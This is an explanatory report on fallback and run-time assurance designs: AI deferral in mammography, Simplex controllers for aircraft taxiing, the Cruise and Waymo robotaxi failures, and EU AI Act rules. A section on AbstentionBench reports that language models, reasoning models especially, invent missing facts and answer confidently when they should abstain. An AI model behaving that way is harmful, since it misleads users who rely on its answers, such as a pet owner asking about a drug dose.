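In a Spanish study, no human read the low-risk scans. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists read only about a third of the exams. According to the abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, their workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, and the study failed to show that this increase was within its acceptable limit. On the newer three-dimensional X-rays, both detection and recalls stayed stable. The detection rate excludes any cancers in the scans that nobody read, which would be found only later.

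### Clinicians who agree too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement would have been better. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar deferral system for liver disease and warns that showing radiologists the AI's result can bias them without their noticing.

CoDoC mostly avoids this problem because the clinician reads a deferred scan without seeing the model's answer. MASAI's radiologists had the software's help and caught more cancers overall, so any bias it caused was smaller than its benefit. They may still have missed some cancers that they would have noticed without the software.

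### Workload and lost skill

The trials count readings, but a deferred scan is likely to be harder than average and take longer. Disagreements also take time. In an NHS study described in Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026), a third expert had to settle more cases between the AI and a human than between two humans. AI probably still saves time, though the savings may be smaller than the headline figures. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that replacing the second reader with Google's model cut reading time by 32% in a simulation using NHS records.

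Hospitals also need enough readers for when the model is unavailable. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 study in Aberdeen in which an old coding error kept 29.1% of women's scans from reaching the AI. The system's own rules excluded 10.4% of the remaining scans, so more than a third of eligible women got no AI reading. A mammogram can wait a few days for a reader, unlike a driverless car that needs help from an overloaded remote operator.

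Radiologists who stop reading routine scans may also lose the skill that makes them a good fallback. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. But trials that compare reading with and without AI don't show how well the same clinicians would perform if the AI were removed after several years. Loss of skill is an added concern with CoDoC because it learns how good clinicians are from old records. If they get worse, it will keep deferring cases to people who can no longer handle them.

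One partial remedy is to send clinicians a random sample of the scans the model is confident about. This would give them practice on ordinary cases and reveal some of the model's confident mistakes, but it would use up some of the time the model saves.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar patients

Deferral based on confidence fails when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. This is most likely with patients or equipment that differ from those in its training data. The English model did worse at the US community centre, whose population it had not been trained on. CoDoC still improved on both the model and the clinicians there, but only after the team retuned CoDoC on local cases. Dvijotham and colleagues report that as few as 40 were enough.

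Retuning requires knowing which patients had cancer, which took 39 months of follow-up in the English data, so a hospital needs some protection in the meantime. When Google's model ran at 12 NHS sites without affecting patients' care, the incoming data differed from what the developers had expected, and the threshold needed recalibrating. A silent trial like this can reveal such a problem before it harms anyone. Fixed exclusion rules also help, because they can send an unusual scan to a person however confident the model is.

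### Do language models know when to decline?

A mammography model produces a score that a separate program can check. Chatbot users usually see only the answer, so the model itself has to recognise when it can't give a good one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 20 language models with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made others by deleting the facts from maths and science problems and leaving only the final question.

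The test measured how often a model held back from answering when it should have, for instance by saying it didn't know or pointing out what information was missing. Results ranged from near perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

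Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, often because they invented the missing facts. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training is responsible, because it rewards definite, correct answers and so encourages models to give one every time.

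The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a confident answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. These findings suggest a version of CoDoC for chatbots, in which a separate detector passes the question to a person when it finds doubt. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they got more false positives, especially from a model trained to keep questioning itself.

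Instructions describing when to abstain helped without causing many more needless refusals. However, a small language model did the grading, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

A clinic shouldn't rely on a chatbot to notice what a patient has left out until someone shows that chatbots do this. For the dog's dose, a web form that requires a weight would be safer than any instruction to the model.

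## Aircraft taxiing: a simple controller behind a learned one

A hospital can hand a case to a person, but a handover may take too long when an aircraft is drifting towards the edge of a runway. Engineers can instead fall back on a second automatic controller that is simple enough for them to prove it works. Researchers have tried this on taxiing (driving an aircraft on the ground). According to Boeing (2025), ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of deaths on commercial aircraft.

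### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system but that nobody has proved safe, a simple and safe controller that stands by, and a monitor that switches between them.

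*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything, and a verified checker then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

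A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha therefore allows any command that leaves the simple controller able to recover. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex, highly optimised normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the flight conditions that the secondary one can handle.

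### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. An aircraft's state includes its heading and speed as well as its position, so an aircraft 4 m from the centre line may be inside the region if it is rolling slowly along the runway, but outside it if it is moving quickly towards the grass.

Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the command, and $w_t$ a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from the set $W$ that the designers allow for. The next state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$. If $S$ is the set of safe states and $b(x)$ is the simple controller's command in state $x$, the recoverable region is

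$$R = \{x_0 : x_t \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ and all } w_t \in W, \text{ when } u_t = b(x_t)\}$$

The monitor accepts a command $u$ from the learned controller only if $f(x,u,w)$ is in $R$ for every $w$ in $W$. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. It can still recover because the aircraft is in $R$, either because it started there or because the previous command passed the same test. An aircraft that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves $S$, provided the model of its motion is right.

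*Certified Control* (2021) uses the edge of this region as the switching condition. A real monitor needs time to react, so it has to switch before the aircraft reaches the edge.

### Calculating the switching point

Suppose the runway edge is 8 m from the centre line and the aircraft is drifting sideways at 1 m/s. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s drifts this fast if it points about 12° away from the line. The system needs 1.5 s to detect the problem and switch, and the backup then needs 3 m to stop the drift. With a drift speed $v$, a delay $\tau$ and a recovery distance $d$, the monitor must act by

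$$p_{\text{switch}} = 8 - v\tau - d = 8 - (1 \times 1.5) - 3 = 3.5 \text{ m}$$

from the centre line. The aircraft will be 5 m out when the backup takes control and will stop drifting exactly at the edge. The learned controller can therefore use a strip 7 m wide on a runway 16 m wide. A slower detector makes the strip narrower:

| Time to detect and switch | Switching point | Strip for the learned controller |
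|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.5 m | 9 m |
| 1.5 s | 3.5 m | 7 m |
| 3 s | 2 m | 4 m |
| 5 s | 0 m | None |

Errors in measuring position narrow it too. If the monitor's position estimate can be wrong by 1 m, the monitor has to act at 2.5 m instead of 3.5 m.

Slowing down makes the strip wider. At half the speed, the drift is 0.5 m/s. If the recovery distance is proportional to the square of the speed, it falls from 3 m to 0.75 m, and the switching point moves out to 6.5 m.

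### The taxiing demonstrations

In Boeing's experimental Deep Taxi system, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. *SAVER* (2024) gives the steering rule for a similar network, TaxiNet, which uses a camera on the wing of a Cessna Caravan:

$$\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$$

Here $p$ is the distance from the line in metres, $\theta$ is the heading error and $\phi$ is the steering angle, both in degrees. When the aircraft is 5 m from the line and its heading is 10° off, the rule steers 8.1° back towards the line. If the network wrongly reports zero for both distance and heading error, the rule doesn't steer and the aircraft continues towards the edge. *SAVER* added noise to the images and found that an aircraft starting in this position was less than 90% likely to be within 1 m of the line after 100 m.

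Collins Aerospace and three research partners built a Simplex system around Deep Taxi for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

- The GPS monitor tracks the aircraft's distance from the centre line by adding up velocity readings. The system prefers this estimate.
- A computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
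- An inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, for use when the other two are unavailable.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data.

One component selects the best position estimate. Another sets the aircraft to normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where it is and where it would come to rest, so the backup action is to brake. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids some unnecessary halts, which matter because an aircraft stopped on a runway can be a hazard.

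To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and tested it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. DARPA (2020), which paid for the work, counted the collaboration with Boeing among its programme's main successes. But Cofer doesn't report how many runs there were or how often the aircraft stopped needlessly, so the tests show that the design can handle this kind of fault, but not how reliably.

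*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports results for a related design. A detector flags images on which TaxiNet is likely to fail, and a fallback then slows the aircraft. This cut the share of starting states from which the aircraft eventually failed by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. The remaining failures show that adding a detector and a slower speed does not by itself provide Simplex's guarantee. The extra computation reduced the update rate from 33 to 25 times a second, adding about 10 milliseconds per update. An aircraft drifting sideways at 1 m/s would move only 1 cm in that time.

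### What the guarantee assumes

The monitor has to detect the danger. ASTM International, a standards body, covers this in a standard for run-time assurance, the general name for designs like Simplex. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) defines the conditions that such a system covers as

$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{F_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

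where $D_{F_i}$ is the set of conditions in which designers have shown that backup $i$ works, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ detects misbehaviour. If the monitors work in any weather but the designers have proved the brakes only on dry runways, the system covers only dry runways. Detection must also come early enough, so ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

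Cofer asks whether engineers can make monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. This is hard for cameras. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types and tests them on runway detection during landing. One type checks that operating conditions are as expected, another rejects inputs unlike the training data, and a third looks for odd behaviour in the network's outputs or internal states. In Cofer's tests, the first might have flagged the time of day and the second the unfamiliar light. But none of them measures the distance to the runway edge, and a network can also give a wrong output for a familiar-looking image.

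The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) estimates how uncertain it is about each runway feature it detects, then applies an integrity check adapted from GPS. This gives the monitor more reliable information than a position alone, but only if the uncertainty estimates stay accurate in new conditions.

The backup has to work as well as its designers assumed. If a wet runway doubles the recovery distance from 3 m to 6 m, the switching point has to move from 3.5 m to 0.5 m. A monitor still set to 3.5 m would let the aircraft go 3 m off the runway. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or make it run late.

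*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks the backup controller's commands while the system runs, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a system of this general kind can return at any time to the last trajectory it found to be safe. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their method prevents collisions in a case study of F-16 groups, even though the neural-network controllers sometimes give unsafe commands. But a trajectory that passed the check may still be unsafe if the brakes are weaker than modeled.

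A single fault also shouldn't be able to disable both the learned controller and its monitor. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden centre-line markings as one possible cause of a taxiing aircraft leaving the runway. Hidden markings could mislead both Cofer's network and the computer-vision monitor, since both rely on images of the line. The GPS monitor doesn't need the line, but the vision monitor's estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from a GPS or vision estimate. Misreading the line could therefore make all three monitors' estimates wrong.

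Shared causes can easily account for most of the risk that the network and the monitor fail together. Suppose each fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. If snow hides the line on one trip in 10,000 and makes both fail, joint failures become about 100 times as common. An attacker could also make both fail. In *GUARDIAN* (2026), small malicious changes to a simulated aircraft's observations make it break its safety limits when it has no safety filter. A monitor that used the same altered observations might miss the danger.

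Switching can also cause trouble. In traditional Simplex, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The design in that paper can return control to the neural controller and retrain it. ASTM requires monitors to support a return, but warns against chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth. An aircraft that stays about 3.5 m from the line could change controllers repeatedly, with a jolt each time. Using two thresholds helps. For example, the backup could take over at 3.5 m and give up control only when the aircraft is within 2 m of the line.

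Cofer's system checks the confidence monitor before it lifts a temporary slow or halt order, because an aircraft can be near the line again even though the network hasn't recovered. A badly trained network will soon let it drift off again.

### Why text models are harder

Ordinary code can check some of a language model's outputs, such as the size of a refund, much as it can check that Sha's list is sorted. But most of what a chatbot writes can't be checked this way, and there is no agreed way to measure how close text is to danger, as there is with an aircraft's distance in metres on a runway.

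One wrong digit can turn a safe dose into a lethal one, so a reply can become dangerous suddenly, unlike an aircraft drifting towards the edge of a runway. A safety classifier doesn't solve this, because its score doesn't measure how many more words or messages it would take to cause harm.

There is also no reliable equivalent of $f$, the rule that predicts the next state. The harm from a reply depends on what the reader already knows and does next, and an attacker can split a dangerous request across several conversations that each look harmless. When a classifier blocks Claude Fable 5, the backup that answers is often another language model, which nobody has proved safe either. A fixed refusal would be much easier to verify, but it could harm someone who needs urgent medical advice.

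Simplex is more useful when a model's actions change something measurable. Suppose a shop lets its agent pay out at most $5,000 in refunds a night, with a limit of $150 each, and up to 10 payments may already be in progress when the monitor acts. The monitor must stop new refunds once the total reaches $3,500, because the payments in progress could add another $1,500.

For the same reason, a language model that plans a robot's route is easier to contain than one that gives advice. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines that use large general-purpose models. A monitor can predict where the machine will go and take control away from the model if necessary, without judging the model's reasoning.

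### The ASTM standard and aviation regulators

Collins Aerospace based its demonstration on the first version of ASTM's standard, which ASTM approved in 2017. The 2021 version, which ASTM still lists as active, is mainly for drones but may also apply to crewed aircraft. It separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross, 8 m in the example above, from the earlier threshold at which the backup takes over. If the backup can't bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, it can stay in control, and the system has failed only if the aircraft crosses the limit.

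The unproven controller can be a person. The standard's example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that lets the pilot fly until a crash into the ground is imminent, then uses an autopilot to pull the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. A person can also be the backup, as in Boeing's design for automatic taxiing, where pilots constantly watch the aircraft and its surroundings. If a pilot took 3 s to notice a drift and respond, the learned controller in the example would have a strip only 4 m wide.

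The standard appeals to developers partly because it aims to let them update the learned part with less recertification. ASTM warns them not to use a backup to excuse a badly designed main controller. Following the standard doesn't guarantee approval. In 2021, ASTM noted that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

Regulators are still working out rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that AI cannot lower safety expectations, and that the evidence required should match both the risk and how far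 people rely on the system. The paper calls for monitoring after deployment but doesn't mention run-time assurance, so it leaves open how much a verified backup would reduce the evidence needed for the network.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's research library, assesses run-time assurance among other methods. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. The project behind it ended in September 2024, so the report is a better guide to the research than to current US policy.

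Boeing and EASA are also using taxiing to work out what regulators should require. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes the joint project's tests of machine-learning systems on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site. Boeing's account of its 2025 tests there gives no failure rates. The company planned more laboratory and field trials, and said it might later test the technology on a commercial jetliner.

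## Driverless cars: when the fallback does harm

Braking is a less reliable backup for a car on a city street than for an aircraft drifting towards the edge of a runway, because a stopped car can block an ambulance. Pulling over isn't always safe either, because there may be someone under the car. Both problems have occurred in San Francisco, the first with Waymo's fleet in 2025 and the second with a Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

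### The minimal risk condition

The driving industry calls a safe state the "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, the classification of driving automation by the engineering body SAE International. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the term overstates how safe this state is. It means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky option, and SAE does not present J3016 as a safety standard.

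J3016 has six levels, from 0 to 5, which determine who or what must bring the car to this condition. Up to Level 2, a human driver supervises constantly and deals with any failure. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted and, if necessary, bring it to a safe stop. At Level 4 the system must be able to stop safely without human help, though it drives only in certain places or conditions. Level 5 has the same requirement without those limits. Cruise's and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they have no driver to correct a bad stop.

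Cruise ranked malfunctions in five levels by how well the car could still drive. At the mildest level, the car finished its shift. At the second, it completed its trip under tighter limits and then went in for repair. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and at the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. After a collision, separate software chose between pulling over and staying where it was, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

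### From impact to pullover

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis. It gives this sequence:

| Seconds after contact | Event |
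|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then starts to pull over about a twentieth of a second later |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects that the wheels are turning unequally and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph |

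The car pulled over because its software got the location of the impact wrong. The software inferred the location from where the sensors had last tracked the object. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that the relevant lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The leg was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software treated side impacts as less serious, so it moved the car to the outermost lane.

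The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite the first mistake.

The car's recognition of the pedestrian became intermittent before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect the decision to pull over, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. Her legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

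Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. A verified backup controller given the same order to pull over would not have helped, because it would have correctly carried out the wrong manoeuvre. The car stopped when it did only because a monitor for mechanical problems detected the mismatch between the wheels. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

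### The software change

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. Cruise wrote that the fault could recur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path, and that with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The notice doesn't explain how the new software decides, so outsiders can't tell whether Cruise improved the estimate of where an impact occurred or made the car stay still after more kinds of collision. The second change would protect against more mistakes, including ones nobody has thought of.

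Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven more than five million miles in total. If such collisions happen at random, on average once every $M$ miles, the chance of at least one in $m$ miles is

$$1-e^{-m/M}$$

This gives a chance of between 5% and 39% over five million miles. Ordinary road testing could easily have missed the fault, so Cruise would have needed to simulate or stage collisions with people lying on the road to find it. Cruise's estimate may also have been too optimistic, since such a collision occurred so early, but a single event is weak evidence.

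The day after the crash, staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose that its car had dragged the woman. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its own investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had gone out of business (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

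Exponent and the law firm that reported on Cruise's conduct were both working for Cruise. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm also worked for General Motors, Cruise's owner, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports are as favorable to Cruise as possible. But the main technical finding is easier to believe because it is embarrassing for Cruise.

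### Moving or waiting for help

Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could see and hear what was happening around the car. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision before it moves. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to move quickly because people had complained about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic.

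As with Chow's rule for mammograms, the car should wait for a member of staff if the expected harm from moving is greater than the harm from waiting. If dragging someone is, say, 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait that minute whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above 1 in 10,000. The chance is almost certainly far higher than that just after a car has hit something that may be a person and lost track of it. This calculation assumes that staff answer within the minute and can see whether anyone is trapped.

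### Waymo's dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Many of them stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also sends a request for a person to confirm that its plan is safe. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes the "fleet response" staff who answer these requests.

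Signals usually fail one or a few at a time, so the cars' requests for confirmation are spread out. During the outage, cars across much of the city met dark signals within the same few hours. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 of them, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some cars stood still while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion.

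At 5:46 p.m. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over or return to base.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by *Fast Company* magazine, reports that one robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. Later public hearings revealed nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. If most of the long stops were at dark signals, there was about one for every four or five of the 7,000 successful crossings Waymo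 reported, which makes that figure less reassuring.

### How the queue grows

Waymo's account doesn't say how many requests its staff received or could answer. Suppose they can answer 100 a minute, and a normal day produces 80. There is rarely much of a wait. If an outage produces 300 a minute, the backlog grows by 200 a minute, and after $t$ minutes

$$\text{backlog} = 200t, \qquad \text{wait for a new request} = \frac{200t}{100} = 2t \text{ minutes}$$

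Ten minutes into the outage, 2,000 requests would be unanswered, and a new one would take 20 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

A fleet of 800 cars can't produce a backlog that large if each waiting car has only one open request. As more cars stop, fewer are left to send new requests, and the backlog levels off when the moving cars send only as many as the staff can answer. If 800 moving cars send 300 requests a minute, about 267 of them send 100. The other 533 are standing still, and at 100 answers a minute each waits about 5.3 minutes. The same calculation gives the other rows:

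| Situation | Requests a minute if all 800 cars are moving | Answers a minute | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 80 | 100 | Few | Short |
| Outage | 300 | 100 | 533 | 5.3 minutes |
| Outage, twice the staff | 300 | 200 | 267 | 1.3 minutes |
| Outage, answers take twice as long | 300 | 50 | 667 | 13.3 minutes |
| Outage, cars ask a quarter as often | 75 | 100 | Few | Short |

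Doubling the staff helps but still leaves a third of the fleet standing still. Having the cars request help less often works better, provided they can cross safely without it. The fourth row may be the most realistic, because a jammed intersection takes longer to assess than an empty one.

Stopped cars can also block one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were stuck behind other robotaxis, and staff who treat each car separately may find this hard to sort out. If three cars are in a line and staff answer the rear two first, neither can move until staff answer the front one. Staff would do better to start with the car that is blocking a fire engine or the most traffic.

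### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so they cross dark signals "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and update the training it gives police and fire crews. In the table's terms, it chose to reduce requests, and it didn't mention hiring more staff in its post.

This is probably the most effective change, but it removes some human checks in conditions where driving is harder than usual. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff had been correcting the cars instead of approving their plans, and Waymo gives no figure. If staff almost always approved the plans, the checks mostly added delay.

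Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. The DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's two robotaxi regulators, said they were looking into the outage. The DMV was also drafting standards for remote drivers. In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to encounters with construction zones.

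The repair did not prevent another mass stranding. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo blamed the congestion, and information about power cuts would have done little to help the cars deal with it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie raised the problem with the state. GSMinfo adds that the city now keeps robotaxis away from large events with geofences, digital boundaries that the cars may not cross.

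### Testing for many failures at once

Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, but that was weak evidence that they would work in a large one. In the example above, an outage that raised requests from 80 to 95 a minute would cause only modest delays, because the staff could still keep up. After ten such outages, a company might reasonably conclude that its fallback worked, but a larger eleventh outage could still leave two-thirds of its fleet stopped.

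A test of one car at one dark signal would miss this problem too, because the car does what its designers intended and gets a quick answer. The company has to test the whole fleet with the staff who support it. It could simulate a blackout across the city, send the resulting requests to the number of people who would be on shift, and measure how long the slowest answers take. It should then make the test harder by slowing the staff down, jamming the streets and cutting off some cars' data connections, since a real disaster could do all of these at once.

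The company also has to decide in advance when to stop taking passengers. At 4 p.m. on 20 December, two hours before the pause, Waymo's press office was still saying that the cars were in service. An automatic limit, such as pausing new trips when the average wait for an answer passes one minute, would have kept more cars out of the affected streets. The limit would have to take effect before the cars get stuck, because a stuck car can't return to its depot.

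### The case for stopping

A car can choose a safe state suited to its situation only if its software has an accurate picture of that situation, and it often needs its fallback because the software doesn't. The Waymo case might suggest that cars should keep moving and that designers should replace the simple stop with such a choice, so that a car on a freeway tries to reach the shoulder and one outside a fire station clears the exit. But Cruise's software did choose its response according to the type of collision, and it chose the wrong one because it had the wrong location for the woman. A rule to stay still after every collision would not have depended on knowing where she was.

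A mistaken stop is also usually easier to put right than a mistaken movement. Most of the cars that stalled in December delayed other people, whereas the Cruise car added to a woman's injuries within seconds. But a 40-minute delay to an ambulance could be fatal.

Stopping is a good default, but when the car should move again depends on why it stopped. After a collision, someone may be underneath, so the car should stay where it is until a person has checked. That danger doesn't apply when the car has stopped because a traffic light is out. If nobody has answered its request for help after a minute or two, and it can see the intersection clearly, it could take its turn like any other driver, or turn into a side street and park.

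Philip Koopman, who wrote the analysis of the Cruise crash, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cause collisions and cut mobile networks at the same time. Cars that had crashed should then stay still until someone checked that they were safe to move, but they couldn't contact anyone to do it. Rescue crews would need a way to move the cars themselves.

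## What laws and standards require, and how often

AI laws and standards rarely require the kind of proof that Koopman wants from robotaxi companies. Most focus on testing the main model, and few of those that mention a fallback require testing it.

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. One of the seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, covers resilience to attack and what the Commission calls "a fall back plan in case something goes wrong". The Guidelines give two examples of a fallback: switching from a statistical method to fixed rules, or asking a human before continuing. The Guidelines are voluntary and don't set a testing schedule.

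### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned parts of the Guidelines into law. Its strictest rules for AI products apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers can achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. The article also requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It doesn't name prompt injection, but it covers inputs designed to make a model err.

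Article 14, on human oversight, requires that a person be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Stopping safely is easier for a refund agent than for an aircraft in flight. A stop button also works only if someone presses it in time. Cruise's remote staff, for example, connected too late to keep the car still.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before selling them, including against the requirements of Articles 14 and 15. If a developer relies on a backup to satisfy Article 15, those tests should arguably cover the backup too, though the Act doesn't explicitly require this. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

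The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU AI Act, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, lists 11 changes to the Act, none of them to Articles 14, 15 or 55.

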